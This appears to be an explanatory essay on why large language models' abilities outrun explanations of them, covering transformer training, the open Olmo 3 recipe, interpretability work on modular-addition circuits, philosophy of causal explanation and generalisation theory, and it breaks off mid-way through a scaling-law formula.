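# Why the abilities of large language models outrun the explanations of them, and what that means for trust

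## What do developers know about a language model, and what do they not know?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Most developers then train the network further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. They hold conversations, translate, summarise documents, solve mathematical problems and write computer code, and no programmer wrote rules for any of these abilities. The network instead contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which an automatic procedure sets during training.

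Developers can describe exactly how they train a language model, but many of them say they cannot explain the resulting model. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard University, compared the work to gardening in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. A gardener can plant a tomato seed, water it, weed around it and get a tomato plant without knowing how the plant works. Cal Jeffrey reported in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* that Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude, regards the models as grown rather than built. The strongest version of the claim is that nobody, inside or outside the companies, can give a full causal account of why a finished model handles human language so well, and that this would still be true if everyone could read every parameter and every training document.

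In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of what researchers then agreed on, Sam Bowman wrote that no technique could yet satisfactorily explain what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model uses when it produces an output. He thought a network with hundreds of billions of connections might be too complex for any precise explanation that a human could follow. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's computations from its internals, has advanced since then, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still describes its results as partial explanations of processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities.

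The companies do not dispute the claim, according to Axios' 2025 column *Behind the Curtain*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at a 2024 summit in Geneva, "We certainly have not solved interpretability." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Sean Trott recalls a reviewer who criticised one of his manuscripts, saying that researchers already more or less know how transformer language models work. Trott thinks few in the field share this opinion, but it has some basis, since researchers can write down every arithmetical operation these models perform. Whether that counts as knowing how the models work depends on what the operations are.

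### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. The software first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often around 100,000 of them, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

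Every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each token the network computes three shorter vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v. It scores the match between token i and an earlier token j as

qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and token i receives the average of the values under those weights. A layer runs many such computations side by side, each with its own parameters, and each one is an attention head. Take the sentence "The letters that the postman dropped were wet". To predict "were" and not "was", the network needs to know, at the word "dropped", that "letters" is plural. Attention is the only part of the design that can carry this information across the intervening words.

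The feed-forward part works on one token's vector at a time. It multiplies the vector by a large table of parameters, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another table. The hidden units between the two tables are the network's neurons, and a neuron's value on a given token is its activation. After the last layer, a final multiplication and another softmax give a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To write text, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the network again.

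### How training sets the parameters

Nobody knows how to choose good parameter values in advance, so developers start from random ones and let the network predict text whose continuation they already have. They score the predictions with a loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, N is the number of tokens predicted, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is 0.25, the token contributes −log 0.25, or about 1.39, to the loss. The contribution falls to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to zero at a probability of 1.

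Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. After each batch of text the software computes the gradient g, which contains, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. In the plainest version it then moves every parameter a little way against its gradient, θ ← θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate. The rule for this step is the optimiser. A common choice for language models is AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each parameter. At step k:

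mₖ = β₁mₖ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₖ

vₖ = β₂vₖ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₖ²

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ − η · [ m̂ₖ / (√v̂ₖ + ε) + λθₖ₋₁ ]

The average m smooths out the direction of recent gradients, and v tracks their typical size. Both averages start at zero, and the hats mark a correction for this: m̂ₖ = mₖ/(1 − β₁ᵏ), and likewise for v with β₂. Dividing m̂ₖ by the square root of v̂ₖ scales each parameter's step to its own past gradients, so a parameter with small but steady gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and the weight decay term, which contains λ, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero.

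These formulas do not refer to grammar, facts or arithmetic. The developers choose the training text, the size of the network, the loss, the optimiser and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as η that are not learned during training.

Training on raw text produces a model that continues documents, so developers train it further to make it an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on examples of good responses. In preference tuning, they give it pairs of responses and make the better one more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model gives each a score, called a reward, and the optimiser adjusts the parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward may come from checking the final result of a mathematical problem or from running tests on computer code. During these stages,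 some models also learn to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

### A complete recipe

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in the United States, publishes everything about how it builds its models. It released its first OLMo models in February 2024, OLMo 2 that November and Olmo 3 in November 2025, as *Project Greenhouse* (2026) recounts. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the full recipe for two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 has since brought out *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that mixes attention with other kinds of layer, but the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is larger and follows the transformer design described above. These are the main settings for its first and longest stage of training:

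| Setting | Olmo 3, 32B |
|---|---|
| Layers | 64 |
| Numbers in each token's vector | 5,120 |
| Attention heads per layer | 40 |
| Training text | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Batch | 1,024 sequences of 8,192 tokens, about 8.4 million tokens |
| Peak learning rate | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴, after 2,000 warm-up steps |
| Final learning rate | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Limit on gradient size | 1.0 |

Given the batch size and the amount of text, the optimiser changed the parameters roughly 656,000 times in this stage. The released training code specifies the remaining details of the training, including which optimiser was used.

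The team describes the training data just as explicitly. Web pages make up 76.1% of the mix, academic documents 13.6%, computer code 6.9%, mathematical web pages 2.6%, scientific papers in their original typesetting code 0.9% and encyclopedic text 0.04%. For the web portion, the team started with 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, which the team then sampled by topic and quality. Two shorter training stages followed. One used 100 billion tokens of selected material, and the team ran it twice and averaged the resulting parameters. The other used 100 billion tokens with many long documents. Fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning came last. The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million.

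### What the recipe does not tell its authors

Even with all this on record, the Olmo team could not work out from the recipe which abilities it would produce, or why. To choose the mix of data, for example, they trained many tiny models, of 30 million parameters each, on different proportions of the sources. They measured how well each one did, fitted a statistical model to the results and picked the proportions with the best predicted score. In trials with 1-billion-parameter models, the chosen mix gave an error on mathematics of 0.617 bits per byte, down from 0.719 with the sources in their natural proportions. But the procedure does not explain why the mix is good. For the later stages, Ettinger and colleagues concede that the theory is "less developed", so they ran fine-tuning at four learning rates in parallel and kept the best.

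*OLMoE* (2024), from an earlier Ai2 project, reports the same limit. Adding Reddit posts and a collection of instruction data to the training mix brought no consistent gain, and the researchers had no strong intuition for why. In *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (MIT Technology Review, 2024), Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, said that such recipes were more alchemy than chemistry. Boaz Barak of Harvard added that even in hindsight it is hard to say why certain abilities appeared when they did.

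The team also can't learn from the recipe what the parts of the finished network do. In the sentence about the postman, the design guarantees that some attention head must carry the plural of "letters" forward. But neither the recipe nor the list of parameter values shows which of Olmo 3's 2,560 heads do this, or whether the same heads do it in other sentences. Trott describes a gap between levels of analysis, in which researchers know the exact mathematical operations at the lowest level and have a rough description of the components at the highest, but can connect a given component to a given behaviour only by experimenting on the trained model. Such experiments have had some success. Quanta Magazine reports that they have also revealed networks in which several separate groups of components do the same job, and others in which one part takes over when researchers switch off another. My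 short answer to the dissenting reviewer is that researchers can have a complete list of a model's operations without knowing what any of them is for.

The third gap concerns why the model gives a particular answer to a prompt or has a particular habit. Open training data should help here. Ai2's tool OLMoTrace searches the data for long, distinctive word sequences that also occur in the model's answer, according to The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data*. In one case, it found fine-tuning examples that contained the same false information about the model's knowledge cutoff as the answer did. In its announcement of Olmo 3, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Ai2 goes further and promises that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why". A verbatim match can't establish why, because it shows only that the words occurred in training,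 not that the answer would have been different without them.

A direct way to test whether particular documents cause a behaviour is to remove them and train the model again. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, did this with a simplified fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They scored each training example by how much it seemed to contribute to a behaviour, with methods ranging from a simple classifier on the model's activations to a second language model that read every document. They then deleted the top-scoring examples, retrained, and compared the result with random deletion. For most behaviours, targeted deletion did little better, and often did worse. The exception was the model's tendency to refuse requests. The experiment covers one stage of training and updates only a small add-on to the network, so it doesn't settle whether better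 methods would succeed. Researchers at Georgia Tech are also working on the problem, and have estimated how much individual documents shaped Olmo's answers to questions about people's beliefs and intentions (Ai2, *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, 2026).

Closing these gaps requires different kinds of explanation (of training, of mechanism and of individual outputs), and progress on one does not necessarily lead to progress on the others.

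### Trade secrecy and opacity

Someone who uses a commercial model knows far less about it than the Olmo team knows about Olmo 3. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their models for download or disclose the data and techniques behind them, as CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* noted in September 2026. Trott points out that OpenAI's employees presumably know the secret training details and parameter values of ChatGPT's models, even if no single employee knows them all.

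A system is opaque when people can run and inspect it but cannot say what in it causes its behaviour. Opacity is different from secrecy. If a bank's secret credit-score formula is a linear regression with five inputs, publishing it lets anyone see how much each input counts. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains that in a language model, the dependence of the output on the data and the network's structure can be too complicated for humans to comprehend. The model therefore remains opaque even when its weights, data and code are published, as those of Olmo 3 are. The K2 Horizon models, which the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released in September 2026 with their data, code and intermediate checkpoints, extend full openness to a scale of 375 billion parameters.

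Openness does make it easier to investigate what developers don't understand about a model. The first *OLMo* paper (2024) argued that unreleased training data had held back research on how data shape a model's abilities, and Rosser and Lee could not have run their deletions on a closed model. *Introducing Olmicro* presents a suite that Ai2 has since built for this kind of work, with five small models and 1,707 checkpoints saved during training. But staff at the large companies have had this sort of access to their own models from the start, and they say that interpretability remains unsolved.

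## What would count as a causal explanation?

People who say that nobody knows why language models work may mean that we lack an explanation of training, of mechanism, or of a particular output. For the sentence about the postman's letters, an explanation of training would show why a network that learns to predict text comes to match verbs with their subjects. An explanation of mechanism would identify which heads and neurons carry the plural from "letters" to the verb. An explanation of an output would account for why the model wrote "was" on one occasion when it usually writes "were".

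Genetic programming shows how people can have one of these explanations without another. A computer assembles many candidate programs, tests them on a task, and makes new ones by swapping and mutating parts of the best. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, uses this method as an example of how people can end up with a program they can't follow. Selection explains why the winning program does well, since programs that did worse were discarded. But the program may be so long and unintuitive that nobody can say how it does the task.

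Creel also describes LIME, a technique that explains a system's outputs without explaining its mechanism. When a medical system has diagnosed flu, LIME runs the system on similar cases and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. The formula shows the doctor which symptoms counted towards this diagnosis, but not what the system computed from them. Conversely, someone can know the mechanism and be unable to explain an output. On telescopes flown on balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. An engineer who knows exactly how the program works may still be unable to explain a false reading without a record of what happened to the hardware on that flight.

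### Interventions and levels

A causal explanation must do more than describe a pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories that treat causes as means of manipulating their effects. In James Woodward's version, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention must change X without affecting Y by any other route. A barometer reading usually falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down would not bring on a storm, so the reading predicts the storm without causing it.

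*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. It describes a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised to produce some behaviour, and argues that a key virtue of explaining a mechanism is showing how someone could change that behaviour. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the subject of a sentence is plural. This is only a correlation, like the barometer's. If researchers overwrite the neuron's value with one from a singular sentence, and the model switches from "were" to "was", they have evidence of a cause. Switching off or overwriting an internal part to see how the output changes is called ablation. The same test works for the other two kinds of explanation. Rosser and Lee intervened on training when they deleted documents and trained again, and anyone can intervene on the input by changing one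 word of a prompt and comparing the answers.

Researchers also have to decide which level of explanation they want. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels in 1982. The computational level describes what problem a system solves and why, the algorithmic level describes the procedure it follows, and the implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* gives his example of a cash register. Its computational level is the theory of addition, including the rules about zero and the order of the numbers. Its algorithm adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9. Its implementation consists of wires and transistors. The Information Philosopher's *David Marr* quotes a passage in which Marr argues that describing single nerve cells is not enough to understand the nervous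 system, because it leaves out the computational theory.

An explanation of a language model's mechanism has to identify the algorithm that training has put into the parameters, such as a procedure for locating the subject of a verb. *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that engineers understand the hardware, that the software is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, and that developers choose the training objective. These facts seem to cover all three levels, but they don't identify the learned algorithm. The matrix multiplications are common to transformers in general, including a network with random parameters, which can do nothing useful. The training objective only rewards correct predictions, so it doesn't supply the computational level for the learned procedure either.

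### Degrees and kinds of opacity

Philosophers of science met a similar problem in computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thinks most simulations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

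His definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time, so a system can stop being opaque without changing. Because the definition counts only the relevant elements, an explanation may leave out a great deal. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) disputes the emphasis on the person, arguing that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from anyone's limitations.

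Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. People have functional transparency when they know which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency when they know how the code carries it out, and run transparency when they know what happened on one particular run, with its actual hardware and data. The balloon engineer lacked run transparency. Having one kind does not guarantee having another. In machine learning, even functional transparency is ambiguous, because one algorithm does the learning and the network learns another. Everyone can know Olmo 3's learning algorithm in full, but researchers lack functional transparency for the algorithm the network learned.

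### A network that adds

Researchers have made one small transformer almost fully transparent. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. The count returns to 0 after 112, as a clock returns to 1 after 12, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network has one layer, four attention heads, 512 neurons and, going by its published dimensions, about 226,000 parameters. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as a token, with no built-in information about the number's size or order.

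The trained network adds by turning numbers into angles. Its embedding table, which holds the vector for each token, represents the number a by the values

cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113

for five values of k, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. For k = 14, going from one number to the next moves the point by 14/113 of a full turn. As a increases, each coordinate rises and falls in a regular wave, and a larger k gives a wave of higher frequency.

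To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. The attention and feed-forward parts do this with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A full turn brings a point back to where it started, so the return to 0 after 112 needs no separate rule. The final part of the network then scores every possible answer c with a third identity:

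cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. The network adds the scores from the five frequencies and favours the answer with the highest total.

One frequency would hardly be enough. For 100 + 50, the wave with k = 14 gives the correct answer, 37, a score of 1, but it gives the wrong answer 45 a score of 0.998. The other four waves disagree about 45. If all five counted equally, 37 would get a total of 5 and 45 only about 1.4. (The real network gives the five somewhat different weights.)

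Nanda and colleagues first noticed that values throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. They could describe 433 of the 512 neurons well with a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. This evidence was still correlational, so they tested it by ablation. When they replaced those neurons' values with the ones the formulas gave, the loss on the test pairs rose by only 3%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷, and accuracy did not change.

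They then intervened on the path from the neurons to the answer. If the account is right, this path should need only ten directions, one sine and one cosine for each frequency. When the team removed these ten, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a model would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. When they kept only these ten, the loss fell by half. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores also did serious damage, while removing any other frequency did none. The explanation therefore passes Woodward's test, because it correctly identifies both what changes the result and what makes no difference to it. A little remains unexplained, since the short formulas fit the other 79 neurons less well and the five waves account for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

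This account of the mechanism also helped to explain how the network learned. The network got the training pairs right early on, but it did badly on the test pairs until around the 10,000th pass through the data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to look for, they could measure how well the network would do with only those frequencies, or without them, at each stage of training. They found that it first memorised the training pairs. Between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, it gradually built the trigonometric procedure, although its test results hardly changed. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, which required larger parameters, and the test results suddenly improved. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok.

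The explanation of training is still weaker than the explanation of mechanism. Nanda and colleagues write that they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) analyses the process as a contest between a memorising and a generalising circuit, but it only hypothesises that no other circuits matter in modular addition. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) confirmed that a transformer uses similar waves to add four numbers, but said that fully understanding how transformers do modular addition is a challenge, particularly for theory.

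### The same task with a different algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that this example doesn't establish how transformers add in general. They trained two kinds of network on addition modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer, which learned the procedure above, and they named that procedure the Clock. In the other, they fixed the attention weights so that the network always attended equally to both numbers. Both kinds of network got every answer right and put the numbers on circles.

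The network with fixed attention did not use the Clock. The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply a value that depends on a by a value that depends on b. Attention makes this easy, because it multiplies values from different tokens by weights that themselves depend on the input. Without it, the network found a method that avoids such products. It averages the two points, which gives the point halfway between them, inside the circle. For any given answer, the midpoints of all the pairs with that sum lie on one line through the centre. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to, and it can do this with absolute values, which are easy for its neurons to compute. The regions around the lines look like slices, so Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm the Pizza. Its score for an answer c is

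|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on the difference between the two numbers and is close to zero when they lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. A Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, should therefore be less certain about such pairs. Zhong and colleagues found this difference. When they reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle, it failed completely for certain differences between the inputs, and its overall accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. With one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

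The researchers then varied the strength of attention gradually between the two designs. The networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments arranged the numbers on circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, and the paper does not fully analyse their algorithms.

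No test of the answers could have revealed any of this, because the networks gave the same ones. Nor does an explanation of one network's mechanism automatically carry over to another with the same task and nearly the same design. (Whether a single network can have several equally good explanations is a separate dispute.)

### Is the training recipe all there is to understand?

Mathematicians already knew a compact solution for addition, which helped Nanda and colleagues to recognise it. Language may have no such solution. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that a network for a complex task may have no description short enough for people to grasp. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can never lose. Nobody knows a short way to evaluate a position in Go. A few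 rules help a little, but many others also matter.

Lillicrap and Kording think most tasks that people find interesting are more like Go, because the world is full of details that don't follow from anything simpler. They point out that adults know balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. To match people, a network has to store facts like these about thousands of kinds of object. But a programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that can learn to recognise objects. They conclude that, at least for now, people best understand such networks through their architecture, objective and learning rule. They recommend that neuroscientists likewise study how brains develop and learn, rather than expect a short description of the finished result.

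This view is reasonable, and the recipe does carry causal information by Woodward's standard, because changing the data or the learning rule produces a different model. Knowledge of the recipe also transfers to new tasks, unlike a list of weights. But a short recipe does not yet explain training, since the Olmo team's trials with its data mix show that developers can know what to change without knowing what will happen.

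Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compression is also limited. It makes a short and complete account of a language model unlikely, but it doesn't rule out short accounts of particular abilities. A telephone directory is almost incompressible, but one sentence can explain how to look up a name in it. A language model's facts may be like the directory's entries, and the procedures that retrieve and combine them may be much simpler. Lillicrap and Kording accept that approximate descriptions may be useful for some purposes, and they leave open whether people will one day understand a trained network. Researchers have since described some circuits in full language models.

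### "Nothing is hidden"

Kroll, in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, defends a broader version of the view held by Trott's reviewer, who thought that researchers already know how transformers work. He argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. In his view, people built them for a purpose, can always examine how they operate, and can describe them at a higher level by their design and goals or by their inputs and outputs. He adds that focusing on the machinery distracts from questions of power.

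Kroll is right that opacity does not excuse developers, who choose the purpose, the data and the tests whether or not they understand the mechanism. Full access also made the work on modular addition possible, because the team could not have replaced 433 neurons in a system they could only query from outside.

Nobody could follow every step of a large model in practice. The larger Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters, so a person doing one multiplication per second without a break would need about a thousand years to work through its prediction of one token. The main obstacle, as Creel points out, is that someone who had traced every step would still not know how the steps work together or how much each contributes to the result. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water and produces a mountain of tape. Nobody could find the turbulence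 or the temperature in that tape without already having those concepts.

Explaining a network can depend on finding the right concepts. Small transformers can also learn to multiply modulo 113. Researchers had earlier broken the parameters of such networks down into the waves that work for addition, found every frequency present, and suggested that the algorithm was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the apparent mess came from the choice of waves. Modulo 113, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so two such numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is 3⁸, so their product is 3¹², which equals 2. When the analysis used waves in the exponents, only a few frequencies remained, which showed that the network reduces multiplication to addition. Researchers could read all the parameters from the start, so the opacity here was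 relative to what they knew, as Humphreys' definition implies. Alvarado would need other examples to support a kind of opacity that does not depend on the observer.

### "Brains and weather are opaque too"

Another objection is that language models are opaque, but not uniquely so. According to an essay on Crooked Timber (2026), people have long recognised processes whose beginning and end they could see but whose middle they could not. For centuries they used the word "sympathy" for such hidden mechanisms, in the cosmos as well as in the mind. People also have no access to much of what happens in their own brains. This is correct, so opacity alone doesn't set language models apart from everything else.

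The weather is a poor comparison because meteorologists can explain its mechanism. They know the physical laws by which heat, pressure and moisture move air, even if they can't say why a particular storm formed on a particular afternoon. Physicists can also describe a gas well without tracking each atom, using a few variables such as temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording note that this works because the atoms are all alike and interchangeable, and their past states soon stop affecting them. The parts of a trained network are not interchangeable in this way. Climate models can be opaque, but Creel traces this partly to local fixes that programmers have accumulated without theoretical justification, so that part of the opacity comes from the software and not from the air.

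Brains are a closer match. They too store information from experience in a vast number of connections, and researchers lack most of the algorithmic level. But *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points out that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate both a language model's internal operations and its training history, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Lillicrap and Kording are pessimistic, but they have no doubt that a trained network must be easier to understand than a human brain. Still, complete information has not been enough so far. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) already used artificial networks to make this point to neuroscientists. Researchers knew every connection, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule and everything the network had experienced, and they still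 had to ask what it would mean to understand the network.

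## Why does learning to predict the next word produce fluent language?

A model that predicts human text well enough will also write text that resembles it. That much is settled mathematics, but nobody has fully explained why gradient descent finds a model that predicts so well, or why the model can handle sentences that were not in its training data.

### What a low loss guarantees

Let p(x) be the probability that people continue a given text with the token x, and q(x) the model's probability for the same token. The model's expected loss on human text is then

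−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of human text at that point. It measures how much people's continuations vary, and no model can reduce it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the text and the model, which is never negative and is zero only if the model's probabilities match the human ones exactly. Training changes only q, not p, so whenever the expected loss falls, the model imitates human text more closely.

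Suppose people follow "The letters that the postman dropped" with "were" 80% of the time and with "had" the other 20%. A model that matches these proportions has an expected loss of 0.50, which is the entropy of the human distribution. A model that gives each word a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. If a model gives the ungrammatical "was" 10% and splits the rest 80/20 between "were" and "had", its loss is 0.61, so training pushes the probability of "was" toward zero.

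Because the software writes by drawing tokens from q, a model with a very small divergence produces text much like what people write. Most human text is grammatical, so most of the model's text is too. The same argument applies to anything else that is common in human text, including mistakes. But the equation holds for any p and q and doesn't involve a network or an optimiser, so it can't explain how training achieves a small divergence. A low loss on the training text also doesn't guarantee a low loss on new text, since a network might memorise its examples.

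### Sentences outside the training data

Memorisation can't explain fluency, because there are too many possible sentences. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten tokens, but the first stage of Olmo 3's training covered only 5.5 × 10¹² tokens. Most of the possible sequences are nonsense, but a long sentence is still unlikely to have appeared in the training data.

*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues (2025) that tests this more directly. The team trained networks on English-like text in which every verb stood right next to its subject, so the text fitted both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun before it. They then tested the networks on sentences such as "The key to the cabinets is on the table",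 where the first rule gives "is" and the second gives "are". The networks preferred "is", although their training text never separated a subject from its verb.

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary image-recognition networks can generalise well even though they are flexible enough to memorise random labels. Older statistical theory gave researchers little reason to expect this. In the usual view, a learner generalises well only if the range of rules it can represent is limited, because a very flexible learner will fit the accidents of its training data. The researchers trained networks on images labelled at random, so that a picture of a truck might be labelled "cat". The networks learned these labels but could only guess on new images. When the researchers trained the same designs on the correct labels, the networks classified most new images correctly, so a limit on what they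 could represent could not be the reason they generalised.

Researchers also found that larger networks often generalise better. As a model grows, its error on new data may first fall and then rise as it begins to fit noise. Once the model is big enough to fit all the training data exactly, the error can fall again, a pattern known as double descent.

Andrew Gordon Wilson replied in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that older theory can explain these results after all. The theory he relies on asks which rules a learner prefers, and not how many it could represent. Let P(h) be the weight a learner gives to a rule h before it sees any data, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. For n independent training examples, it is true with probability at least 1 − δ that every rule satisfies

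error on new data ≤ error on training data + √{[log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)] / 2n}

If the learner gives more weight to rules with short descriptions, log(1/P(h)) is roughly the length of the rule's description. For 50,000 images in ten categories, a typical set of random labels has no description much shorter than the list of labels itself, whose length is 50,000 × log 10, or about 115,000. The square root then exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. For a rule with a description of length 1,000, the square root is only about 0.1, so the error rate on new images is at most about ten percentage points higher than on the training images. The same network can represent both the random labels and the short rule. It generalises if the data fit a simple rule and the network is biased towards simple rules.

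Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner favour one rule over another that fits the data equally well, and a soft one discourages complicated rules without excluding them. He shows that a polynomial with far more coefficients than data points can also generalise if it favours low-order terms, so this behaviour is not unique to neural networks.

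I find this a convincing answer to the claim that deep learning contradicts statistical theory. The bound shows that a simple solution will generalise, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent should find one during training.

### Why gradient descent might prefer simple solutions

Researchers understand this best in networks that are too simple to model language. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, review several. One is the deep linear network, which consists of layers of multiplications with no non-linear function between them. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues solved its training equations exactly for certain data and starting values. The task separates into independent patterns that connect inputs with outputs, each with a strength s. In a two-layer network, with time in suitable units, the amount a that the network has learned of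 a pattern changes as

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While a is tiny, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s, and it stops growing when it reaches s. A pattern twice as strong therefore emerges in about half the time. The network learns the strongest patterns first, so partway through training it has a simple approximation to the full task. Simon and colleagues note that non-linear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

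The size of the training steps also matters. In a direction where the loss has curvature c, a step of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom of the valley by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate. If c is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and the parameters swing from one side to the other in growing jumps. In experiments with image networks, the highest curvature in any direction rose to about 2/η during training and then stayed there. Large steps thus keep the network out of very narrow valleys. In a wide valley, small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss, so the parameters can be written with fewer digits, which makes the solution simple in the sense of Wilson's bound. But these experiments used the whole training set for every step, whereas developers train language models on small batches.

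Simon and colleagues expect such results to grow into a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They compare it to physics because it would predict averages such as the loss and ignore most individual parameters. The approach already has practical results. For example, one analysis showed that the learning rate for optimisers like AdamW should grow with the square root of the batch size. Still, Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory plays little part in everyday work on deep learning.

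Simplified models have also misled theorists. Very wide networks with the usual starting values are easy to analyse because their internal representations hardly change during training. This also means they don't learn new features of the data, so theories based on them often overestimate how much data a real network needs. Researchers can now solve some models that do learn features, but each covers only part of what real networks do.

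### The scaling law

Researchers can predict a language model's loss much better than they can explain it. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained several hundred models and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

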